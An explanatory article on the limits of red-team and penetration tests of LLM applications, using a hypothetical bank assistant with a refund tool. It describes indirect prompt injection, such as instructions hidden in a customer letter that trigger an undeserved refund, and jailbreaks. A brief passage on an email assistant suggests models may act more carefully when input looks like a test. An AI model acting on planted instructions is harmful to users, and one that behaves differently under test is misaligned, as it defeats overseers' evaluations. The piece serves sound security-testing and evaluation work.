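# What Red-Team and Penetration-Test Engagements on LLM Applications Can and Cannot Establish

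## LLM applications and the ways they are tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. An LLM application is a product that a company builds around such a model, like a customer-service chat or an assistant that sorts email. Besides the model, it contains instructions, documents, connections to other software and a user interface, and any of these can fail. Companies therefore pay outsiders to attack their LLM applications, and many later cite the results to customers, auditors and regulators as evidence that the product is safe or secure. The strength of that evidence depends on which parts the outsiders attacked and how.

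### The parts of an LLM application

A hypothetical bank offers its customers an assistant inside its mobile app. When a customer types a question about a charge, ordinary web code checks that the customer has logged in and passes the question on. Other code fetches relevant documents, such as recent statements, the fee schedule, and perhaps a letter from a shop about a disputed payment. The developers have also written standing instructions, called the "system prompt", in which they tell the model to discuss only the logged-in customer's account and to refund only certain fees. The application combines the instructions, documents and question into a single text and sends it to the model, which the bank probably rents from an AI company. The model returns either an answer for the customer or a request to use a tool, which is a function in the bank's own software. With one such tool, the assistant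 can issue small refunds on its own, but it passes larger ones to a clerk with a recommendation. Filters, which are often smaller models, check the text on its way in and out.

The refund tool is the obvious target for an attacker because it moves money. The documents are attractive because they hold other people's financial details, and because anyone who can get a letter into the file can put text in front of the model. The system prompt is worth stealing mainly because someone who knows the exact refund rules can shape a claim to fit them. From the model itself, an attacker may want only free use of an expensive service, or a screenshot of the bank's assistant producing abuse. Attackers are interested in what the filters miss. The web code has the same kinds of flaws as other web code. For example, if changing an account number in a request brings up a stranger's statements, an attacker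 can steal them without using the model.

It is easy to overlook that last kind of flaw when focusing on the AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper on the divide between AI specialists and traditional security testers, argues that AI red teams would test more thoroughly if they also considered a system's non-AI components. Microsoft's training page *What is AI red teaming?* distinguishes tests of the base model from tests of the application around it, and notes that application tests can reveal failures beyond the model's own safety mechanisms. This distinction matters to the bank because its supplier may have tested the model for months but has never seen the refund tool or the letters in the file.

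### What changes for the tester

In SQL injection, an old attack, text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction. LLMs offer no such separation. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the system prompt and the user's input are both plain natural-language text, which the application feeds to the model together. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that the model only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The agency thinks it very possible that developers will never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection.

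Those attacks are called prompt injection. A user or a third party supplies text that makes the model act against the developer's intent. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the chat. In the indirect form, the attacker hides it in material that the model will process later. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* gives the example of a web page that a user asks an LLM to summarise. At the bank, the text could be hidden in the shop's letter. The customer who asks about the disputed payment has done nothing wrong and may never see the hidden text.

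A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its safeguards are meant to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. People often use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, and the two overlap, but an attack can be one without being the other. A letter containing instructions that cause an assistant to issue an undeserved refund is a prompt injection, yet it contains nothing offensive and would pass any filter for harmful content. Coaxing the assistant into writing racist jokes is a jailbreak, even though no money moves.

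A second difficulty is that the same input can give different outputs. Most LLM applications pick each next token partly at random, so an attack may fail once and succeed on an identical attempt a minute later. Ordinary software varies much less, though bugs that depend on timing also come and go, so Microsoft overstates the contrast when it says that in traditional engagements the same technique on the same input always produces the same output. It is therefore sensible to repeat each test and report how often it succeeded. Many tools do not support this well. *AVISE* (2026), a paper that presents a framework for security tests of AI systems, cites an earlier study's conclusion that most such tools for language models treat each run as an isolated event.

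The product also changes during testing. When the bank's developers reword the system prompt, the model's answers change in ways that nobody can predict from the wording, and Microsoft advises running the red-team exercises again. The same applies to a new version of the model.

A test also needs a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides what counts as a failure. If the assistant pays a refund to someone who isn't entitled to it, the judge can confirm the failure from the ledger. If it tells an anxious customer that a disputed payment "should be fine", reasonable people will disagree about whether it failed. The standard that judges apply can vary a good deal. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared widely used collections of test prompts and found several definitions of harm among them. One collection relies on the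 preferences of human raters, another on whether the output violates the model's own safety constraints, and a third on a fixed list of categories such as violence and self-harm. The same output could be a failure under one definition and acceptable under another.

### Five activities that go by similar names

A penetration test, or pentest, is a time-limited, authorised attempt to find exploitable weaknesses within an agreed scope, and it ends in a report. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as going beyond automated scanning, with skilled people working within limits on time, resources and skills, under rules that all parties accept beforehand (text reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's page *NIST 800-53 CA-8*). A red-team engagement is authorised adversarial testing aimed at a goal or a class of harm. The bank might ask pentesters to spend two weeks looking for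 weaknesses in the chat service and the interfaces behind it. It might ask a red team to obtain one refund that nobody is owed, by any permitted route, or to find out whether the assistant treats customers worse when they write in dialect. Red-team work on LLM applications often covers both security and harmful content, which require different skills. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* assigns security work to people with a traditional security background and calls for ethicists, lawyers or similar experts to assess content findings.

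An automated scan runs a stored or machine-generated set of attacks against a target and checks the responses for signs of failure. NVIDIA's free scanner, garak, covers more than 120 categories of vulnerability. More elaborate scans use one model to write the attacks and another to judge the replies. Scans are cheap and easy to repeat, but their main weakness is that they rate each vulnerability by itself. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 guide to testing ordinary networks, warns that this can leave an assessor "falsely confident" when several minor vulnerabilities combine into a serious one. The bank's assistant, for example, summarises letters from strangers, which looks minor, and pays small refunds without asking anyone, which the bank accepted on purpose. Together, these may let a stranger's letter cause a payment.

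A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws that fall within published rules. The company pays per accepted report rather than by the hour, so participants look wherever they expect to find something. An academic benchmark is a fixed and usually public set of test prompts with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe two, AdvBench with 500 items and HarmBench with about 2,400. Neither covers the bank's refund rules. Developers can also patch or train a model against prompts that everyone can download, which is why NVIDIA holds that a low benchmark score reveals weaknesses but a perfect score does not show that a model is secure.

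| Activity | Who pays | Who chooses the targets | How long it lasts | What comes out | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The company, or a customer that demands one | Company and testers, in an agreed scope | Usually days or weeks | A report listing findings | The company; others often get a summary |
| Red-team engagement | The company or the model's developer | The client sets the goal, the team picks the route | Weeks, sometimes months | An account of which goals the team reached and how | The company; the public sometimes gets selected examples |
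| Automated scan | Whoever runs the tool | The tool's authors, through its stock of attacks | Minutes to days, repeatable | Counts of failures by category | Whoever ran it |
| Bug bounty | The company, per valid report | Participants, within published rules | Open-ended | Separate reports of single flaws | The company; the public if it agrees to disclosure |
| Academic benchmark | Research funders, universities, AI companies | The researchers who built it | A short run on a set that may stay in use for years | A score for each model | Usually everyone |

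The rows describe typical cases, and engagements differ most in the last column. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six red-team exercises on well-known AI systems and found that the organisers of only half of them published specific examples of the risky behaviour the testers elicited. One exercise's organisers published a full set of 38,961 attacks. Where the subject was national security, the organisers withheld the details as too sensitive. The rows also overlap. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that the more automated forms of red teaming blur into benchmarking, and a pentester may well begin with a scan.

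### The history of "red team"

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, instead write that the US military coined the term for its own people who played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union. In both accounts, the red team's job was to expose bad plans by thinking like an opponent.

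Computer security adopted the practice in the 1960s, when several users began to share one machine. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, carried out "penetration studies" of early shared systems for the government. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), a panel reporting to the US Air Force noted in 1972 that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they tried to get around the security controls of existing systems. The panel asked for $8 million to research systems with a different design, in which a small core of software would guard all access. It thought that finding and patching holes until the tiger teams failed would be expensive and probably futile.

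By 2003 the term "red team" was already widely used, with more than one meaning. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, acknowledged "different views about what constitutes a red team" and counted stand-in adversaries, devil's advocates and boards of independent advisers as red teams. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red teaming for AI, but the practice became common there only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. At the DEF CON hacking conference in summer 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make leading models produce harmful content. That October, a US presidential order, since rescinded, included red-team results in its plans for oversight.

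Definitions of red teaming still differ. NIST's online glossary defines a *red team* as a group that emulates an adversary's attacks on an organisation to improve its defences. Its separate entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often together with its developers, and does not require an adversary. NVIDIA, drawing on interviews with practitioners, lists manual work as a defining feature, while *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a version in which models do both the attacking and the judging. *AI Red Teaming*, a sales page from the testing firm Evolve Security, describes red teaming as one component of a penetration test. Majumdar and colleagues think most of this misses the original point, which was to question a plan before anyone built it.

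Interviews with practitioners show the same split. In those conducted for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outside firms saw red teaming as adversarial simulation to detect technical risks, while a risk manager saw it as checking in advance for harmful output. Of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 treated it as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts and two as detecting inappropriate content. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students, so the counts reflect research practice more than commercial practice. Still, the bank could order an "AI red team" from two firms and get a week of determined attempts on the refund tool from one and ten thousand automated prompts scored for rudeness from the other.

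### Risks outside the chat window

All five activities mostly examine what a system does when someone attacks it. But some harms are sociotechnical risks, which depend on how people and institutions use a system and not on its outputs alone. For example, the clerk who approves the bank's larger refunds might open every file in the first month. The assistant's recommendations are nearly always right, the queue grows, and the bank cuts a colleague's post, so by the sixth month the clerk approves whatever the assistant recommends. The same mistaken recommendation that the clerk would have caught in the first month now loses the bank money or denies a customer a refund that the bank owes. A tester who types at the assistant for two weeks can find the mistaken recommendation, but the test won't cover the clerk's habits unless someone has included them in it.

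Majumdar and colleagues list this sort of over-reliance among the things red teams should examine, and say that current practice concentrates on the model instead. This is partly because of what contracts cover and partly because a two-week engagement is too short to observe habits over six months.

Anyone who receives a test report on the bank's assistant therefore needs to answer three questions. Did the testers test the model, the whole application, or the application together with the people who use it? What does the result prove about that target? And what will the bank's customers, auditors and regulators think it proves?

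## What a finding and a clean result can prove

Suppose the bank's testers persuade the assistant to pay a refund that nobody is owed, then repeat the same steps in a fresh session and it pays again. They have proved that the assistant can fail with this model, system prompt, set of tools and filters. They haven't shown how often it would fail in ordinary use, because they went looking for the failure and recorded the attempt that worked. They also haven't shown how much damage it would do in production, where the refund limit may be higher than in the test environment, or a fraud team may catch the payment quickly.

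Test results can depend heavily on configuration. VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic described in February 2026 and has since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

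A finding also doesn't show how many similar flaws remain. Under some conditions, though, testers can estimate how likely the next session is to produce a type of failure that nobody has seen yet. The classic Good-Turing estimate divides the number of types that have appeared exactly once by the number of sessions. If 200 sessions have produced six such types, the estimate is 6/200, or 3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs an upper bound on this probability that a developer can check after every session, stopping once it is low enough. In records of real coding agents, which contained 538 types of failure, the method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to bring the bound under 10%. It works only if the test sessions resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. Pentesters choose inputs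 because they expect trouble, so the bank can't apply the method to an ordinary pentest report.

A clean result proves only that a particular procedure did not succeed. In an unusually large test, described in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) put a secret in an email assistant's files and invited readers of a programmers' forum to extract it. Within three days, 1,600 senders had made 4,000 attempts, and none of them got the secret. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, reports that the number of attempts had reached 6,000 by June.

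The procedure had gaps, though. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant began to skip emails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, its memory file contained a note that the traffic was probably a coordinated security exercise. Most of the attacks were single messages, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with twenty exchanges would be more dangerous. Willison found the result surprising and encouraging, but still advises against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

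### Herley's argument

By Herley's (2016) argument in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, no number of failed emails could have proved that assistant secure. People who protect something want bad outcomes never to happen. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but going without one for any length of time doesn't show that it is secure, because one could still happen later. For example, Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but by this reasoning that doesn't show whether the password was safe.

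One successful attack refutes the claim that a system is secure, but nothing can refute the claim that it is insecure, because that would require observing that the system is secure. For the same reason, nobody can disprove a claim that a measure is *necessary* for security, since they would have to observe that a system without the measure is secure. If a consultant tells the bank that its assistant is not secure without a second filter, no possible event will prove the consultant wrong. If the consultant instead says that the second filter is *sufficient* to stop letters from triggering refunds, a single letter that triggers a refund despite the filter will disprove the claim. Herley worries that defensive measures therefore accumulate, because new attacks can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one.

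I can't find an exception to the argument when "secure" is used without qualification, and Herley's own exceptions all depend on qualifying the claim.

One way to qualify such a prediction is to name a period. Adding "within 90 days" to "someone will obtain an undeserved refund" makes it possible for the prediction to fail. Another way is to name the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. The bank could give the second filter to a random half of its customers and predict less refund fraud in that half. Herley warns that this takes a lot of data when attacks are rare. If one user in a million falls victim each year, a significant difference would probably take several years and millions of users to appear.

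A mathematical proof can also establish that a program has some property, provided that its assumptions hold. *The HACMS program*, an account of a US military research programme on provably correct software, describes how the programming-languages researcher John Regehr stress-tested compilers, the programs that translate source code for a machine, and reported 325 bugs. One compiler, CompCert, came with a proof of correctness, and its bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. Six years of processor time turned up no bugs in its middle section, where every other compiler had some. The bank could try something similar by capping refunds in ordinary code, outside the model's control, and proving that no request can produce a refund above the cap. The proof would not show that any refund under the cap was deserved.

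Testers have to rely on sampling for whatever a proof does not cover. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines proof and sampling because sampling alone is impractical for extreme reliability. To certify a failure rate of at most one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion runs without a failure. For less extreme targets, the number of runs is manageable.

### The rule of three

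The figure of three billion comes from a formula that also works for small tests. Suppose that testers make *n* independent attempts, and that each has the same probability *p* of causing a failure. The chance that all of them come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed it in a medical journal in 1983, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how doctors came to use such bounds for complications that had not yet occurred in a trial.

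Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI testing. AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/520, or 0.58%. The exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/520), gives 0.57%, or about one in 174. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, a test of this size would catch at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.57%, because that probability would also depend on what people knew before the test.

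A bound of one in 174 still allows for many failures. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

The bank's testers make 300 attempts to obtain an undeserved refund, and all of them fail. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. Suppose the assistant has a flaw that works once in 1,000 tries on average. The chance that all 300 attempts miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, so the bank would probably get a clean result despite the flaw. An attacker who can try 1,000 times has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of obtaining at least one undeserved refund.

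### Retries in practice

If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. The paper cautions that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty.

The formula can overestimate how often repeated attempts succeed. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company's account of how it tested the model, includes a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. On that benchmark, 3.1% of single attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% success within fifteen attempts, but the measured figure was 20%. For Opus 5, the single-attempt rate was 0.2%, and the formula predicts 3% within fifteen attempts, compared with a measured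 2.0%. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so many retries go into scenarios where attacks almost never succeed.

The error can go the other way when an attacker learns from each failure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-duplicate attempts, independent variations and adaptive attacks all produce different curves, and recommends that testers set the number of attempts in advance and report success at each stage. The bank's 63% therefore applies to an attacker who makes independent attempts with the same odds each time, whereas one who has worked out which letter succeeds needs to send only that letter.

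What a clean result can prove also depends on whether a failed attempt loses earlier progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier test in which an AI agent had to complete a task in four steps. The testers had started the agent ten times from a prepared starting point at each step, and it had failed all forty times. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1% over 185 attempts in deployment. If it keeps the steps it has already completed, they show this for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than it was from the prepared starting points, which the test does not check.

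The bank has some control over this. An attacker can keep asking while the letter stays in the file, but if the bank closes the account after one suspicious request, the attacker has to start again with a new identity and a new letter.

### How far a clean result should move an opinion

The rule of three puts a ceiling on a rate but doesn't say how much more confident anyone should be. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the system's risk is elevated, and that it is acceptable. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the test procedure produces a failure if the risk is elevated, and *q*₀ the probability that it produces one if the risk is acceptable. A single clean trial has probability 1 − *q*₁ under the first hypothesis and 1 − *q*₀ under the second. For *n* independent clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

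[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds of elevated risk before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 means the test provided no evidence, and a smaller ratio means stronger evidence of safety. Kaur converts ratios to bits, where each bit halves the odds.

Suppose a red team would succeed against a risky assistant 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. A failed campaign is then one ninth as likely if the assistant is risky as if it is acceptable (0.1/0.9), which amounts to 3.17 bits of evidence that it is acceptable. A bank that began with even odds should now put the probability that the assistant is risky at 10%. Suppose instead that the bank runs a fixed set of prompts, each of which triggers a failure 0.1% of the time in a risky assistant and 0.05% of the time in an acceptable one. About 4,400 prompts would have to run without a failure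 to provide as much evidence, and 520 would provide only 0.38 bits.

Now suppose the team would succeed 90% of the time against a risky assistant but also 85% of the time against an acceptable one. The ratio for a failed campaign is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, so the bank's probability of elevated risk falls only from 50% to 40%. Five such campaigns in a row provide 2.92 bits, less than one campaign by the more discriminating team. The two success rates could easily be this close if the goal is too loose. Almost any competent team can get almost any assistant to say something embarrassing, so failing to do so once reveals little about the refund tool. Kaur chose all these rates for illustration, and they do not describe real teams. They show why a high attack success rate is not enough to make a procedure informative, apart from the problems of comparing such rates between systems.

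Kaur uses the costs of the two possible mistakes to set the highest ratio at which the bank should release the assistant. If releasing an unsafe assistant would cost the bank 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay, and the bank starts from even odds that the assistant is safe, it should release only if the ratio is 1/100 or less. The table below gives the number of clean, independent trials that Kaur requires for various claims. Every row after the first two compares the failure rate at the top of the column with half that rate.

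| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below some stated bound, at 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| They fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
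| They fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The upper bound on the failure rate in the table's top row is always available, but it can be weak. Ten clean trials, for example, show only that the rate is below 26%. AdvBench is large enough for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold for a failure rate of one in 100. For a rate of one in 10,000, a clean result supports only the bound of one in 174. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most that anyone could feasibly run. On that assumption, no clean result can even halve the odds for failures as rare as one in 100,000.

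The bank can use Kaur's table without knowing the assistant's actual harm rate. In the formula, each column is the rate under the hypothesis of elevated risk, so the bank can use the rate it would refuse to accept. Kaur describes the columns as the harm rates of different categories, which makes the table look circular, as if the bank had to know the rate before it could interpret the test. The number of clean trials needed also depends on the comparison rate, which the table sets at half the elevated rate. For an elevated rate of one in 100, a tenfold shift takes 458 clean trials with that comparison, but 230 if the comparison is an assistant that practically never fails.

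Showing that one version is safer than another takes far more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the bank would need about 3,700 prompts for each version. If it tested each version with AdvBench's prompts instead, the chance would be 23%.

### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. In a 520-prompt test comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the riskier system should fail about five times. A clean result from it would be surprising, so that result carries 3.8 bits of evidence. When failures are rare, a clean result is expected from either system and carries almost no evidence, while a single failure is nearly twice as likely to come from the riskier one. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a single failure carries almost one bit and a clean result 0.004 bits. For 520 prompts,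 the two are equally strong at a failure rate of 0.13%, and that rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

Kaur mentions, though the paper's abstract does not, that if the riskier system's failure rate is 1%, a single failure in 520 prompts is also evidence of safety, because that system should have failed about five times. A clean result is just stronger evidence of safety. The two results support opposite conclusions only when the rate is below about 0.27%, so a clean result outweighs a failure as opposing evidence only between 0.13% and 0.27%. At 0.2%, for example, the formula gives 0.75 bits towards safety for a clean result and 0.25 bits towards risk for a single failure.

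All of this concerns rates. If the bank only wants to know whether a stranger's letter can cause a payment, one reproduced payment proves that it can, however many other trials are clean.

### What counts as one trial

The formulas assume independent trials, and testers can badly miscount them. An expert might send the assistant a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply. If the expert misreads an early reply, the next ninety messages may all pursue the same unworkable approach. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a different tester, or at least a fresh start, with no shared notes. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, also counts an adaptive attack with several passes as one trial.

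Counted this way, a two-week pentest by one team may be a single trial. The rule of three is useless for a single trial, since one clean result only puts an upper bound of 95% on the team's success rate. The trial can still be valuable because of its likelihood ratio, as with the team that would have succeeded nine times out of ten against a risky assistant. Its value then depends on how well the team can tell risky systems from acceptable ones, not directly on how many messages it sent.

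Fixed prompts raise a milder version of the problem. They are often variants of a few templates, and a model that resists one variant of a template will probably resist the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

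In Anthropic's results for Opus 5, two environments had nearly identical success rates, but the successes clustered quite differently. In a coding environment without extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the successes were spread across 13 of 40 scenarios. In a computer-use environment, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in one of 14 scenarios.

The same document contains a clean result. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 web-browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the attack success rate, while treating each scenario as one trial gives 2.3%. The right bound depends on how alike the ten attempts were, which can't be determined from the success counts alone. Irarrázaval's 4,000 emails have the same ambiguity, since one person sent twenty variations in four minutes.

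Disclosures sometimes count failures by prompt even though testers sampled several responses to each one. Kaur cites the 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, but the card did not include how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers could therefore calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per response, which is the more relevant rate for users.

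### Positive controls

When a red team finds nothing, the assistant may be sound, or the team may be unable to find the flaw. To tell which, the bank needs a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. It could plant a weakness in a copy of the assistant and give the copy to the same team without telling them. The share of such campaigns that succeed estimates *q*₁. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

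*Bounded Loops* (2026) tested an automatic checker on 209 deliberately broken variants of some software and 62 sound ones. The checker made no mistakes, but the paper reports error rates of up to 1.8% on the broken variants and up to 5.8% on the sound ones, rather than zero. An earlier version gave an upper limit of 1.4% for the broken variants because it divided by all 271. The paper corrected this after an outside reviewer pointed out that only broken variants can be wrongly accepted, so the sound ones should not be counted.

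Anthropic's browsing test includes a rough control. Without the safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios on Opus 5 and 81 on the older Opus 4.8, so at least some of them could work. Irarrázaval had no such comparison and wrote that he would like to repeat the challenge with weaker models.

A control can still mislead, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. If the model behaves more carefully when its input looks like a test, as the note in the email assistant's memory suggests it might, the success rate on the control will also overstate what the same team could have found in the real target.

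### Objections to the calculations

The most serious objection is that attackers choose their inputs. The bank's bound of 1% applies to the kinds of attempt its testers made, and an attacker who tries something else may succeed every time. Kaur accepts this, and states that a clean result on test prompts puts no limit on failures in deployment unless something links the two. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. However, those messages came from ordinary users. Checking whether benchmark prompts resemble real attacks would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Differences between tests and real attacks can also make a test too harsh. Anthropic notes that the attackers in its adaptive tests could practise on the scenarios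 they attacked, which real attackers usually can't.

The rate *q*₀ is hard to estimate because doing so requires a system whose risk is known to be acceptable, which is what the testing was meant to establish. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value, a cautious choice because it makes the evidence look weaker than it is. This works if the highest plausible value is 30%, but leaves little evidence if it is 85%.

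Kaur also assumed the failure rates used to assess existing benchmarks, because published estimates for leading models are scarce. The broad conclusion is that these benchmarks are adequate for failures at one in 100 and inadequate at one in 10,000, and it does not depend much on the exact rates assumed. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and the paper favours skilled campaigns, which security companies sell, over fixed prompt sets. The mathematics is easy to check, but no measured values of *q*₁ and *q*₀ yet show that commercial teams are as discriminating as the favourable example assumes.

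### What a report would have to state

Kaur proposes a template of 22 items that a report should contain before anyone relies on a clean result. Most of the items require no new measurements. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about AI models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. The table below groups the items and fills them in for the bank, assuming its 300 attempts were 30 families of ten similar prompts.

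| Items in Kaur's template | The bank's entries |
|---|---|
| Harm category, procedure, trial unit | Undeserved refunds; fixed prompts; one prompt |
| Trials, failures, responses per prompt | 300; 0; 1 |
| Correlation within families, effective sample size | 0.1 (assumed); about 158 |
| 95% upper bound, plain and adjusted for similar prompts | 1.0%; 1.4% |
| Smallest difference the test was designed to detect, and its power | Not set in advance |
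| Required likelihood ratio, with the costs and prior odds behind it | 0.01; costs of 100 to 1; even odds |
| *q*₁, *q*₀ and evidence per trial | 1% and 0.5% (assumed, no control); 0.007 bits |
| Likelihood ratio achieved | 0.22 if the prompts were independent |
| Strongest claim supported | The odds of a 1% failure rate fall by a factor of 2 |
| Similarity to real use, consistency across rewordings, success of unfamiliar attacks | Not measured |
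| Whether the true rate may be too low for any feasible test | Unknown |

The adjusted bound of 1.4% comes from a model that lets the failure rate vary between families. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which would give 1.9% here.

The bank required a ratio of 0.01 and achieved 0.22 at best. To meet its standard for a 1% failure rate, it could run 915 independent prompts without a failure. It could instead commission three campaigns as discriminating as the one in Kaur's example, each by a different team starting from nothing, and all three would have to end without a successful attack.

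## How commercial engagements are scoped

Before any of those campaigns begin, the bank and a testing firm have to agree in writing on what the testers will attack and what they may do to it. Two documents usually record the agreement. The statement of work lists the systems to test, the days of work, the price and what the firm will deliver. The rules of engagement set out which actions the bank forbids, whom the testers call if something breaks, and when they must stop. What goes in each document varies. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, for example, puts the scope in the rules of engagement, along with the threat model, which describes the attacker the testers are supposed to imitate.

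Each limit in these documents also rules out some findings. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a red team that tests a bank's premises. Lockpicks may be essential for testing the building, but they could make employees suspicious of a tester who is trying to talk their way in. If the bank is more concerned about people talking their way in, a test by a team equipped to pick locks may give it a false sense of security.

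### The first call

The bank must first pick a firm. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security, publishes a guide for such buyers called *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*. It separates simple systems, such as chatbots, from advanced ones, such as agents that call tools. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, a trade-press summary, lists what the criteria expect of a vendor. For a simple system, the vendor should be able to hold long adversarial conversations, try out personas and attack the document search. For an advanced one, it should also test whether an attacker can tamper with tool calls, plant instructions in the system's memory, or get an agent with a user's rights to invoke an administrator's tools.

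The refund tool makes the bank's assistant an advanced system, though it looks like a simple one. If someone from purchasing describes it as "a chatbot for customer questions", the testing firm may quote for the wrong test.

Some of the warning signs in the criteria show up on this first call, such as a promise of complete coverage or a service that examines only the model's output. Others are harder to recognise. A firm that passes off a stock collection of jailbreaks as its own work won't say so, and only someone who knows the public collections would notice it in a sample report. The bank should also ask how long the firm keeps prompts and outputs and whether an outside AI company receives them, since the firm's attack tools may run on a rented model.

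### The systems on the list

The firm will then want diagrams of the system and network. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has the lead tester start from these and trace where the model's inputs come from and where its outputs go. The tester also collects the system prompt, details of the filters, the permissions of any plug-ins and the results of earlier red-team work by others. The guide treats the whole system as the target, not just the model.

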